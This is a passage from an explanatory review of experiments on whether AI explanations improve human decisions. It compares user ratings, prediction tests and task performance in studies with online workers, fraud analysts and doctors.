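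This takes a lot of work, so Hoffman and colleagues propose using it with only 10 to 12 participants in a larger study. They also recommend using more than one method, because people who draw a better diagram don't necessarily make better predictions. Testing understanding is most useful for finding out why an explanation succeeds or fails. It can't replace a measure of performance, because people sometimes do a task well with a poor understanding of it. Hoffman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people controlled a simulated industrial process successfully with a limited and even incorrect understanding of it.

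### Task performance

Accuracy is the most common measure of performance. *Explain to Decide* (Rogha, 2023) uses the term "complementary team performance" for when a person and a model together do better than either alone. Group B achieves this, making 84 correct decisions with the model, compared with 73 for its members alone and 75 for the model alone.

The explanation may not be the reason for the score, because people might also have scored 84 after seeing only the model's answers. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study in which people and a model together did better than the model alone, but showing explanations didn't help significantly more than showing how confident the model was. For this reason, Rong and colleagues recommend including a group that sees no explanations. If an experiment compares only different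 explanations, one of them will usually do best even if none helps.

Decision time also matters, but it should be judged together with accuracy. If people in group A take 5 seconds per decision and people in group B take 30, group B spends about 42 minutes more on the 100 decisions and gets nine more right. The extra time is probably worthwhile for loans but not for sorting holiday photographs. Researchers can also measure how quickly people learn. Hoffman and colleagues suggest counting how many practice cases users need to reach a set standard.

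Some explanations are meant to help people find faults, such as individual wrong answers, bugs or a model's reliance on a feature it shouldn't use. Researchers test these explanations by counting the faults people find. Rong and colleagues report mixed results. In one study, people spotted biased decisions with 89 per cent accuracy, while in another they found about half of the problems. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people with explanations were less able to notice wrong predictions. Researchers also need to count false alarms, because a user who rejects every answer will catch every error.

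Performance is the best evidence that an explanation helps with a task, but it doesn't show how people reached the result. If doctors score 84 with a model, they may have used its advice selectively, as group B did, or ignored it and scored 84 on their own. Measures of reliance can distinguish these cases. But *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists 23 studies that measured performance, 12 that measured speed and only two that measured reliance, which it defines as willingness to give the machine control of the task.

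### Results from 97 papers

Rong and colleagues searched five years of papers from the main conferences on machine learning and human-computer interaction. The table shows how many of the papers they list measured each quantity, and the effect of explanations compared with no explanation. Many papers measured more than one.

| Quantity | Papers | Effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 31 | Positive in about half of the comparisons |
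| Felt understanding | 22 | Mostly positive |
| Tested understanding | 25 | Mixed |
| Usability, including satisfaction | 48 | Mixed |
| Performance with the model | 20 | Often positive, but sometimes no significant effect |

The most consistent effect of explanations was that people felt they understood the model better. Results on tests of understanding were mixed, so this feeling is weak evidence that they did understand it. Of the 38 papers that measured felt or tested understanding, only nine measured both, so most couldn't compare the two. For satisfaction, Rong and colleagues cite three papers that found an improvement and four that found no significant effect.

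The results for performance are more encouraging, especially for explanations that highlight important features in a text. They also depend on who the users are. In a study by Paleja and colleagues, explanations helped novices but made experts perform worse, so an average over both groups could hide both effects.

These counts are rough because they give a study with a dozen participants the same weight as one with a thousand, and a small study may find no significant effect because it has too few people to detect one. The papers also tested different explanations on different tasks, so "mixed" could mean explanations help in some settings and not in others. Rong and colleagues advise researchers to record both what people say and what they do, because the two are often only weakly related.

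## When simplified tasks and user ratings point the wrong way

A researcher who picks an explanation by its user ratings may pick the wrong one if those ratings are only weakly related to people's performance. The same could happen with a simplified task. Buçinca and colleagues tested both possibilities by using the same two kinds of explanation in a prediction task and a decision task.

### Judging the fat in a meal

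Participants saw 24 photographs of meals and were asked whether fat made up at least a given percentage of the nutrients on each plate. A simulated AI answered the same questions and was right three quarters of the time. For half of the photographs, it explained its answer with four pictures of meals it treated as similar. For the other half, it listed the main ingredients it had recognised. Both kinds of explanation could reveal a mistake. One set of pictures showed that the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and one list included avocado and bacon for a plate of apples and beets.

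In the prediction task, 183 people saw the meal's true fat content and the AI's explanation, and predicted the AI's answer. In the decision task, 102 people answered the question themselves. Of these, 18 worked alone, 19 saw the AI's answers without explanations, and 65 saw its answers with both kinds of explanation.

| | Similar examples | Recognised ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's answer** | | |
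| Preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
| Average trust, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| **Deciding for themselves** | | |
| Preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |
| Average trust, out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Most people who predicted the AI's answers preferred the examples, while most people who made decisions preferred the ingredients. But people caught more of the AI's mistakes with the examples. Each question had only two possible answers, so missing a mistake meant giving the AI's wrong answer. This over-reliance was 37 per cent with examples and 52 per cent with ingredients. Choosing the explanation that most decision-makers preferred would therefore have let more errors through.

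Over all 24 meals, the difference nearly disappears, with people scoring about 74 per cent with examples and 73 per cent with ingredients. This is because the AI was usually right, and people did slightly better with ingredients in those cases.

### Attention as a possible cause

Buçinca and colleagues think the preference changed because the two tasks demand different amounts of attention. People predicting the AI's answer have to study the explanation, since it is their main clue, while people judging a meal can glance at the photograph and accept the AI's answer. People tend to avoid mental effort when they can, even in serious tasks such as medical diagnosis.

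In the prediction task, people rated the ingredient lists as slightly more demanding, perhaps because they had to work out how fatty each ingredient was, so they preferred the easier explanation. In the decision task, they could skip that work, and Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people accepted the AI's answer without checking the list, and may even have thought the AI more competent because its explanation looked harder.

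A third study gives this account some support. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, did the decision task in person while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the examples and ten found them easier to understand, which resembles the result of the prediction task. Talking about the explanations may have made participants pay more attention. If so, thinking aloud, which Hoffman and colleagues recommend for studying what users understand, can change how people use an explanation.

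However, the eleven graduate students may have preferred the examples for other reasons. They also tended to agree with the AI's mistakes more often when it showed examples, the opposite of the online result. Buçinca and colleagues report no ratings of mental effort from the online decision task, so their explanation of why participants liked the ingredient lists there is reasonable but untested.

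### How much the reversal proves

The experiment is often useful as a warning against simplified tasks, but only preference and trust changed direction, not the scores on the simplified task. People predicted the AI equally well with both explanations, and their total decision scores did not differ significantly either. A researcher who relied on the prediction scores would still have called the result a tie and missed that people would catch more mistakes with the examples.

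This was also a weak version of forward simulation. Participants could see the true fat content, so anyone who always predicted that the AI would be right would have scored 75 per cent, 11 points more than the average participant. A test that made this strategy useless might have shown a difference between the explanations.

The change in preference may also have a simpler explanation. People in the prediction task had to say which AI they would prefer if they were judging the fat content of meals. They had never done that task, so they may just have been wrong about it.

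The decision task was not very realistic either. Buçinca and colleagues class it as application-grounded because members of the public could plausibly use such a tool. But the AI was simulated, and the participants were online workers who earned $5 and had no stake in the meals. Someone with heart disease choosing her own dinner might read the explanation more carefully. The experiment therefore compares two artificial tasks, one closer to real use than the other. It also compares only one pair of explanations, so it can show that a reversal is possible but not how common they are.

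Two findings hold despite these objections. People may prefer different explanations when predicting a model's output than when making decisions with its help, and decision-makers may miss more of the model's errors with the explanation they prefer. These findings are unlikely to be due to chance, because Buçinca and colleagues repeated both online experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

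People who saw explanations rated their trust in the AI higher than people who saw only its answers (3.56 against 3.17), and they also made more correct decisions (74 per cent against 68). The ratings therefore matched performance when explanations were compared with no explanation, but they were not higher for the explanation with which people caught more errors.

### Do ratings match prediction scores?

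*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) compared user ratings with a stricter test of prediction. The 32 students in the study predicted a model's outputs before and after seeing explanations, so each student's first score served as a baseline. In the forward-simulation test, the explained examples differed from the test cases, so the explanations could not give away the answers. The model was wrong in half of the test cases, so a student who always assumed it was right would score only 50 per cent.

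The students worked with either film reviews or records that a model used to predict people's incomes. They also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". The study tested four methods besides LIME. Anchor gives a rule under which the output rarely changes. Prototypes show a similar known case. Decision boundaries show edits that would flip the output. The fourth method combined LIME with these three. The gains below are in percentage points.

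| Method | Rating, reviews | Gain, reviews | Rating, incomes | Gain, incomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.78 | 1.0 | 5.36 | 11.3 |
| Anchor | 3.86 | 1.7 | 4.99 | 5.0 |
| Prototypes | 4.45 | 3.7 | 4.20 | 1.7 |
| Decision boundaries | 3.85 | −1.9 | 4.61 | 5.3 |
| Combination | 4.47 | 3.8 | 5.10 | 0.3 |

LIME had the highest rating and the largest gain on incomes, which was the only statistically significant gain in the table. The combination had the second-highest rating on incomes but almost no gain. Prototypes had the lowest rating on incomes, but across both kinds of data they improved predictions about altered inputs by 9.5 points, the only significant gain on that test.

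Hase and Bansal also found no evidence that students were more likely to predict correctly after seeing an explanation they had rated highly. For the film reviews, raising a rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points. They warn that this doesn't prove there is no relationship, but even a gain of 5.2 points would be modest.

The averages in the table look better for ratings, with a correlation of about 0.5 between rating and gain across the five methods for both reviews and incomes. But five methods are far too few to distinguish that correlation from zero, particularly when the margin of error on each gain is around ten points. A real correlation of that size would be useful to researchers, who usually want to choose between methods rather than between single explanations.

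*Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (2023) reports a clearer mismatch. People predicted more of a system's outputs correctly with decision trees than with text explanations, but their ratings did not match these scores. However, people with little computer science experience improved more with a modified text than with a tree.

### Do prediction scores match decisions?

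A good prediction score is useful to a decision-maker only if it leads to better decisions. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this with pre-registered hypotheses in four experiments with about 3,800 online participants.

Participants estimated the prices of flats in New York with the help of a linear model. Some saw a model with two features (number of bathrooms and floor area), and others saw one with eight. In each group, half saw the model's coefficients and half saw only its predictions. The researchers chose flats for which both models gave the same rounded prediction, so any difference in participants' behaviour came from the model's presentation.

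In the first two experiments, participants guessed the model's prediction for each flat, saw the actual prediction and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw a two-feature model with its coefficients were clearly the best at guessing the predictions. However, they followed the predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without coefficients, and their own price estimates were not meaningfully more accurate. Following the model more closely would have helped, because it was more accurate than the participants on ordinary flats.

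The coefficients also made one kind of error harder to catch. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the coefficients corrected this price less than people who couldn't, even though the coefficients showed the cause of the error.

This harm disappeared in the third experiment, where people estimated every price on their own before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, except among people who also saw a warning that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers distracted people from the flat itself.

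Their result complicates the explanation from the meal experiment, because participants in the first two experiments had to think about the model before every decision. A lack of attention to the model therefore can't be the whole reason why good predictions didn't improve decisions. Participants may have needed to pay more attention to the flat. Green and Chen, whom Buçinca and colleagues cite, likewise found that people decided best when they had to commit to an answer before seeing the algorithm's.

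Prediction scores still helped identify the worst presentation, although the model that was easiest to predict brought no advantage. People who saw all eight coefficients had the most trouble predicting the model's output, followed the model least and made the worst price estimates. The researchers noticed this pattern only after running the experiments, but it appeared in both of the first two.

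### Do explanations improve decisions at all?

A proxy measure can only predict which explanations improve decisions if some of them do. Early results were discouraging. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), people tended to do better when they saw an AI's predictions, but explanations brought no further improvement. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) then pooled results from nine articles, including the meal experiment. Explanations improved performance over predictions alone by 0.07 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.30, so on average they could be harmful or moderately helpful.

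*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) covered three times as many articles. Among 7,706 participants, explanations added 0.09 standard deviations to the effect of the AI's advice, and this time the result was statistically significant. If people's scores had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the gain would be slightly less than one extra correct decision per hundred. By comparison, people with both advice and explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help.

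Even this small gain may be an overestimate. It was 0.28 in the studies with the greatest risk of bias, such as those that excluded many participants after assigning them to groups, but 0.05 and not statistically significant in the most careful ones. The averages also combine different tasks, and a few unusual results accounted for most of the variation between studies.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) used results from 106 experiments to compare a person and an AI working together with the better of the two working alone. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations, and including an explanation made no significant difference. This is weaker evidence about explanations than Haag's, because the experiments with explanations also differed in other ways from those without.

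The person's own ability mattered much more. In one set of experiments, people alone classified 81 per cent of bird pictures correctly, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. With fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

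Explanations may do little on average because they help in some cases and harm in others. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed an experiment that had shown no overall benefit from explanations. It found that they improved people's performance when the AI was right and worsened it when the AI was wrong.

These results help to explain why ratings mislead. Rong and colleagues found that explanations usually make people feel they understand a model better, so ratings will tend to favour having an explanation even if decisions barely improve. It will also be hard to use ratings to rank explanations whose effects are nearly equal, and Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions (0.11), similar examples (0.07) and counterfactuals (−0.02). The meta-analysis excluded studies in which people predicted a model's output, so it can't show whether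 explanations that raise prediction scores also tend to improve decisions.

It also measured accuracy only while people had the AI's help, but some explanations may be more useful for teaching people to make better decisions themselves. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), people's skills improved more when explanations compared the AI's choice with the one a person would probably have made, and their decisions with the AI were no less accurate. But *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024) found that explanations helped no more than predictions alone while people had the AI's help, and that there was no lasting improvement after the help was removed.

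### Explanations written by language models

Language models can write fluent reasons for their answers, which might be easier to use than a list of scores. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 online participants and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Participants predicted whether students would pass a course or whether people earned more than a certain amount. They saw the model's prediction either alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. None of the explanations significantly changed participants' accuracy, but they made people follow the model more, whether it was right or wrong.

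Longer justifications can also make people less accurate. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people rated material with different kinds of AI assistance. When the AI was wrong, they were significantly less accurate if they saw its judgement with its evidence and reasoning than if they had no help. Seeing the judgement alone did not significantly reduce their accuracy. Conversation may not solve the problem. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) found that people performed no better when they could chat with a language model about a prediction model than when they had a fixed set of questions and answers.

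Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from that of its explanation. Twenty-seven people solved visual puzzles first alone, then with the AI's answer, and finally with an explanation, which was either text from a language model or a heatmap.

| | Correct answers | Average confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
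| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| With the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| With an explanation as well | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved people's accuracy, while the explanation only raised their confidence. Anyone who judged the explanations by confidence would have wrongly concluded that they improved accuracy, when that improvement came entirely from the answers, which had no effect on confidence.

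### When cheap measures were right

Cohen and colleagues got a very different result with logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Eighty people answered ten questions each, with help from an AI that got six right.

| Help | Correct answers | Felt understanding, out of 5 | Trust, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 48.5% | | |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 3.26 | 4.00 |
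| Answer and expert's explanation | 55.5% | 3.85 | 3.80 |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 72.5% | 4.40 | 4.45 |

People did much better with the language model's explanations than with any other help, and better than the AI did alone. They also gave these explanations the highest ratings. The three kinds of added help ranked in the same order on felt understanding as on accuracy, but on trust, probabilities ranked above the expert's explanations. Even with the language model's explanations, people corrected fewer than half of the AI's mistakes.

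The results for the puzzles and the logic questions may differ because readers can check an argument about a logic question line by line against the question, but must redo most of the work to check a description of a visual pattern. Cohen and colleagues did not test whether this was the reason, and each group had only 20 people, but the gain was large enough for ratings and performance to agree easily.

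A large difference in the accuracy of explanations can also affect how well people perform. In *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020), people used an AI that recognised activities in videos. The AI's answers alone did not significantly help them. With accurate explanations, they worked faster and made fewer errors than without the AI, but inaccurate explanations were worse than none. Checking the explanations for accuracy would therefore have predicted which version worked better.

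*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes a more specific computed measure, which estimates how much an explanation adds to the information people already use in their decisions. The measure is consistent with the results of two experiments that the paper reanalyzes. Explanations helped people judge which texts were deceptive, but made little difference when people judged whether a text was positive or negative, because those explanations contained little information that people weren't already using. The paper suggests having a small group do the task without explanations first, then choosing explanations that supply the information those people missed.

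## Tests on the real task: explanations for fraud analysts

Online workers and students have supplied most of the evidence on whether explanations improve decisions. They usually have little at stake and seldom know the task well. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, instead worked with professional fraud analysts. They argue that an experiment needs four things to show whether an explanation is useful in practice:

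- a real task, scored by what the organisation is trying to achieve
- real data from the setting where the system will run, including its errors and oddities
- real users, who have the knowledge to interpret an explanation and whose unaided work is a realistic baseline
- a design that isolates the incremental benefit of the explanation, with enough decisions to detect it

An experiment can meet the first three requirements and still tell researchers nothing about explanations.

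### A missing comparison

Amarasinghe and colleagues give the example of a 2018 study by Lundberg and colleagues, in which five anaesthetists looked at records of past operations and judged whether the patient was at risk of hypoxaemia, a dangerous shortage of oxygen in the blood. They worked either from their own knowledge alone or with a model's prediction and a SHAP explanation. The results were good evidence that the whole system could help. But no anaesthetist saw the prediction without the explanation, so the prediction could have produced all of the improvement, and the explanations might even have reduced it.

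The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes another experiment, which included the missing comparison between an AI's prediction alone and a prediction with an explanation. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time without AI, 87.7 per cent with an AI's prediction, and 88.5 per cent when they also saw a heatmap. The prediction alone therefore accounted for 5.2 points of the six-point improvement, and the 0.8 points added with the heatmap were not statistically significant.

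### Reviewing suspicious orders

Amarasinghe and colleagues built on an earlier experiment reported in *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021). The same three professional analysts took part in both studies, which used orders from the same online retailer.

The retailer's model is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. It gives every order a fraud score from 0 to 1,000. The retailer automatically approves orders that score below 500 and rejects those above 617. Analysts review the orders in between, along with some that the retailer's own rules flag. They therefore mostly see orders for which the model's predictions are uncertain, and explaining those predictions may not help much.

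For each order, an analyst can see the addresses, the items, the customer's device and the history of the card. The explanations added a list of the six features that contributed most to the score, with red for features that raised it and green for those that lowered it. The researchers compared LIME, TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP for models made of decision trees) and TreeInterpreter, another method for such models. All three used the same layout, so differences in appearance could not affect the result.

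The methods often disagreed about which features mattered. Jesus and colleagues found that TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53 per cent of their listed features, while LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5 per cent.

### The first experiment: half the orders were fraudulent

Jesus and colleagues chose a sample in which exactly half the orders were fraudulent. The analysts reviewed 200 orders with the order data alone, 200 with the model's score as well, and then 300 with each kind of explanation. They had to approve or reject every order.

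| Information shown | Correct decisions | Frauds caught | Legitimate orders blocked | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

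The analysts were slowest but most accurate with the data alone. The score made them faster but reduced their accuracy to about chance. With explanations, they regained between 5.5 and 8.7 of the 11 points they had lost.

The evidence for this pattern is fairly weak. The drop from 62 to 51 per cent had a p-value of 0.08, so it was significant only because the study used a threshold of 10 per cent instead of the usual 5. Amarasinghe and colleagues later wrote that the first study had found a statistically significant gain from explanations, but Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain over the score alone was not significant.

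The artificial mix of orders is a more serious problem. Half the orders in the test were fraudulent, compared with only about 15 per cent of those that analysts normally review. The error rates in the table imply that the analysts still approved about three quarters of the orders or more. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts who expect fraud to be rare may do worse on a sample where it is common.

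The mix of fraudulent and legitimate orders, which the researchers chose, also affects which condition looks best. Suppose the analysts had made each type of error at the same rate as they did in the test, but only 15 per cent of the orders had been fraudulent. Their accuracy would have been about 77 per cent with the data alone, 72 per cent with the score, and between 78 and 81 per cent with explanations, so the data alone would no longer have come first. Neither paper makes this calculation, and analysts might make different errors on a realistic sample.

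### Putting a price on mistakes

Accuracy also counts every mistake equally. For the retailer, approving a fraudulent order for a $2,000 laptop is much worse than blocking a legitimate order for a $20 book. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue that the retailer lost to the analysts' mistakes.

The study estimated the cost of each mistake from sales records and conversations with the analysts. For example, if an analyst blocks a legitimate $100 order, there is a 50 per cent chance that the customer doesn't try again with another card, which costs $50 on average. There is also a 10 per cent chance that the customer never comes back. The study values a customer's future orders at three times the current one, or $300, so this adds $30, bringing the total cost to $80.

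If an analyst approves a fraudulent order for $100, the retailer loses the goods, refunds the real cardholder and pays a surcharge. It may also attract more fraud. The study sets this cost at three times the value of the order, or $300. With these figures, the measure is:

percent dollar regret = (0.8 × value of legitimate orders blocked + 3 × value of frauds approved) ÷ (4 × value of all legitimate orders)

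The 4 in the denominator is the value of the order itself plus three times that value in future orders.

The paper's formula for regret adds the cost of missed frauds but gives the weight for that cost, α, as −3, which would make every missed fraud lower the regret. The appendix describes a penalty of three times the order's value, so α should be 3. With that weight and orders of equal value, the analysts' error rates with the model's score would give a regret of about 9.1 per cent, close to the 8.9 per cent that the paper reports.

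An invented example shows how regret and accuracy can give conflicting results. Two analysts each review 100 orders worth $100, of which 15 are fraudulent. The possible revenue is 85 × $400 = $34,000.

| | Legitimate orders blocked | Frauds approved | Correct decisions | Cost of mistakes | Percent dollar regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious analyst | 16 | 2 | 82% | $1,880 | 5.5% |
| Lenient analyst | 5 | 10 | 85% | $3,400 | 10.0% |
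| Approving every order | 0 | 15 | 85% | $4,500 | 13.2% |

The lenient analyst makes fewer mistakes than the cautious one but costs the retailer nearly twice as much. Approving everything would be as accurate as the lenient analyst.

Some of the prices are guesses. For example, the researchers couldn't estimate how many blocked customers try another card, so they assumed half. They also set the prices after the experiment, which could have let them pick values that favoured a particular result. To check, they recalculated the regret with many other combinations of values, and none produced a significant difference between conditions.

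### The second experiment: the real fraud rate

For the second experiment, Amarasinghe and colleagues kept the fraud rate at 15 per cent and used 500 orders in each condition. They also let analysts escalate an order to a senior colleague, as they can at work. The study counted every escalated order as a correct decision but added ten minutes to the time it took.

Two new conditions served as placebos. In one, the explanation listed features picked at random. In the other, it listed irrelevant details, such as the seconds in the time of the order or whether the price contained a 4. If these helped as much as real explanations, the benefit would have to come from something other than the content, such as analysts being prompted to think more carefully.

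The last column shows how often analysts gave the highest rating for confidence in their decision.

| Information shown | Correct decisions | Percent dollar regret | Frauds caught | Escalated | Average time | Sure of decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order data only | 76.6% | 9.5% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 s | 12% |
| Data and score | 82.2% | 8.9% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51.3 s | 24% |
| With TreeSHAP | 81.9% | 9.7% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67.3 s | 27% |
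| With TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 10.0% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 65.6 s | 33% |
| With LIME | 83.2% | 11.6% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 57.7 s | 36% |
| With random features | 82.7% | 9.0% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 s | |
| With irrelevant features | 81.2% | 9.7% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62.2 s | |

This time the score helped analysts, who made significantly more correct decisions with it and took 28 seconds less per order. About 22 of those seconds came from escalating orders less often, since the study added ten minutes for each escalation. The regret hardly changed, because the score mainly stopped analysts from making the cheaper mistake, blocking legitimate orders. They caught about the same share of frauds as before.

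Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy, regret or the escalation rate. The explanations slowed the analysts by 6 to 16 seconds per order, and the difference was significant for TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter. The retailer cares about speed, so on this evidence the explanations made things slightly worse.

With LIME, the analysts were nevertheless sure of 36 per cent of their decisions, compared with 24 per cent when they saw only the score, and they more often rated the available information as good. Regret was highest with LIME, although the difference may be due to chance. If the extra confidence had affected the analysts' behaviour, they should have escalated fewer orders, but they didn't.

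LIME's high ratings are also odd because, in the first experiment, the same three analysts had rated it significantly lower than the other two methods for helping them decide quickly. The two studies asked different questions, so the answers don't strictly contradict each other. But a company that chose a method based on its analysts' opinions could easily have rejected LIME after one study and adopted it after the other.

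The fake explanations led to about the same accuracy and regret as the real ones. Analysts rated the available information much worse with fake explanations than with no explanation, so their ratings did distinguish real explanations from fake ones. But, as in the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, the ratings were a poor guide to which explanations improved decisions.

Interviews after the experiment suggest some reasons. One analyst stopped using explanations that didn't make sense, which saved time. Another read each one carefully and checked it against the order. The experiment itself may have prompted some of this checking, in which case explanations would slow analysts down less in their daily work. The analysts also wanted information that a list of six features doesn't provide, such as whether the reasons matched their team's past decisions and how accurate earlier explanations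 had been.

### How large a benefit could the study have missed?

Amarasinghe and colleagues report the experiment's statistical power (its chance of detecting a real effect) only for decision time, although power matters at least as much for accuracy.

The following calculation is not from the paper. It assumes that analysts get 82 per cent of decisions right with the score alone, that the decisions are independent, and that the researchers use a two-sided test with the usual 5 per cent threshold. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from p₁ to p₂, each condition needs about

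n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

decisions. For a rise from 82 to 85 per cent, this is 7.85 × (0.1476 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.0009, or about 2,400.

| True gain from explanations | Chance of detecting it with 500 decisions per condition | Decisions per condition for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 6% | 23,000 |
| 3 points | 25% | 2,400 |
| 5 points | 59% | 820 |
| 7 points | 88% | 390 |

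The study could therefore reliably detect a gain of about seven points, but would probably have missed a gain of three. Its looser significance threshold of 10 per cent raised the chance of detecting a three-point gain only from 25 to 36 per cent. The first experiment was even less sensitive, because Jesus and colleagues chose 300 orders per explanation to detect a difference of 15 points.

Amarasinghe and colleagues also combined the three real explanations into one group of 1,500 decisions. Average accuracy in that group was 82.0 per cent, against 82.2 per cent for the score alone. Under the same assumptions, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +4 points. Explanations like these probably don't give this team a large benefit, but a small one is still possible. The average effect in Haag's meta-analysis, which might amount to slightly less than one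 extra correct decision per hundred, would be far too small to detect in either experiment.

The explanations could also be harmful. At the real fraud rate, 500 orders include only about 75 frauds. The analysts caught around 37 of them with the score alone and 29 or 30 with each real explanation. This difference was not significant, but if real, it would be expensive for the retailer. Regret is particularly hard to estimate from so few frauds because missing one expensive order can change it noticeably.

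The unrealistic sample had the advantage of including more frauds, because half of its 300 orders were fraudulent. To include 150 frauds at the real rate, a researcher would need twice as many orders as the second experiment used, and professional analysts have limited time to review them.

### Three analysts and a fixed order

The study is also limited by having only three analysts. With more orders, researchers could estimate more precisely how explanations affect these three people, but they would learn little about other analysts. Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that the three were all the analysts available for this work, so the result does apply to the team that would have used the system. The analysts differed considerably in speed, but the main results held after the researchers adjusted for this. A new employee, or a team at another company, might use explanations quite differently.

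With only three analysts, the researchers couldn't give each condition to a different group. Instead, they randomly assigned each order to a condition, and every analyst went through the conditions in the same sequence. The analysts started with the data alone, then got the score, and then saw the explanations one method at a time, beginning with TreeSHAP and ending with the fake ones.

This makes it hard to separate the effect of the information from the effect of practice. The analysts may have been more accurate with the score partly because they had already reviewed 500 orders. TreeSHAP may have slowed them down most because it came first and they hadn't yet learned to skim the explanations. The fake explanations may have done little harm because the analysts were ignoring explanations by then, which would make the fake ones a weaker placebo.

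Practice is a less convincing reason why real explanations did not help. If the analysts were improving throughout the experiment, the later conditions should have had an advantage, yet accuracy with explanations was no higher. Fatigue could have cancelled out the effect of practice, and varying the order of conditions between analysts would have helped to rule this out.

The experiment also differed from the analysts' ordinary work. They reviewed past orders, so their mistakes had no consequences, and one analyst found the work much less stressful than usual. They didn't get the regular feedback on mistakes that they get at work, which might have taught them when to rely on an explanation. Their managers change priorities with the season, for instance asking for faster reviews around Black Friday, while the study used a single set of prices throughout.

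Amarasinghe and colleagues describe their conclusions as drastically different from those of the first experiment. That description fits the results for the model's score, which lowered accuracy in one study and raised it in the other. The second study changed the fraud rate, the options and the number of orders at once, so nobody can tell which change was responsible. The results for explanations were much more similar. Analysts were slowest with the data alone in both studies, and explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy over the score in either one.

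### Recent experiments with doctors

Doctors are easier to recruit in large numbers than one retailer's fraud analysts, and some recent medical experiments have found that explanations help. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists decided whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. The AI's explanation marked a region of the image and named a feature that dermatologists use to recognise melanoma. Average accuracy rose from 79.9 per cent with the AI's diagnosis alone to 82.7 per cent with the explanation, a statistically significant gain.

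Each dermatologist saw only 16 images, so the gain amounts to less than half an extra correct diagnosis per person. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The design also shares two weaknesses with the fraud experiments. Half of the lesions were melanomas, a far higher share than dermatologists normally see. Everyone also diagnosed the images first with the AI's diagnosis and then again with the explanation, so seeing the images twice could explain some of the improvement. Chanda and colleagues argue that doctors remember medical images poorly, but no group saw the images twice without explanations, which would have tested whether the second look helped.

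In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by randomly assigning 101 American radiologists to different groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from scans and short descriptions. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points (confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2) more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

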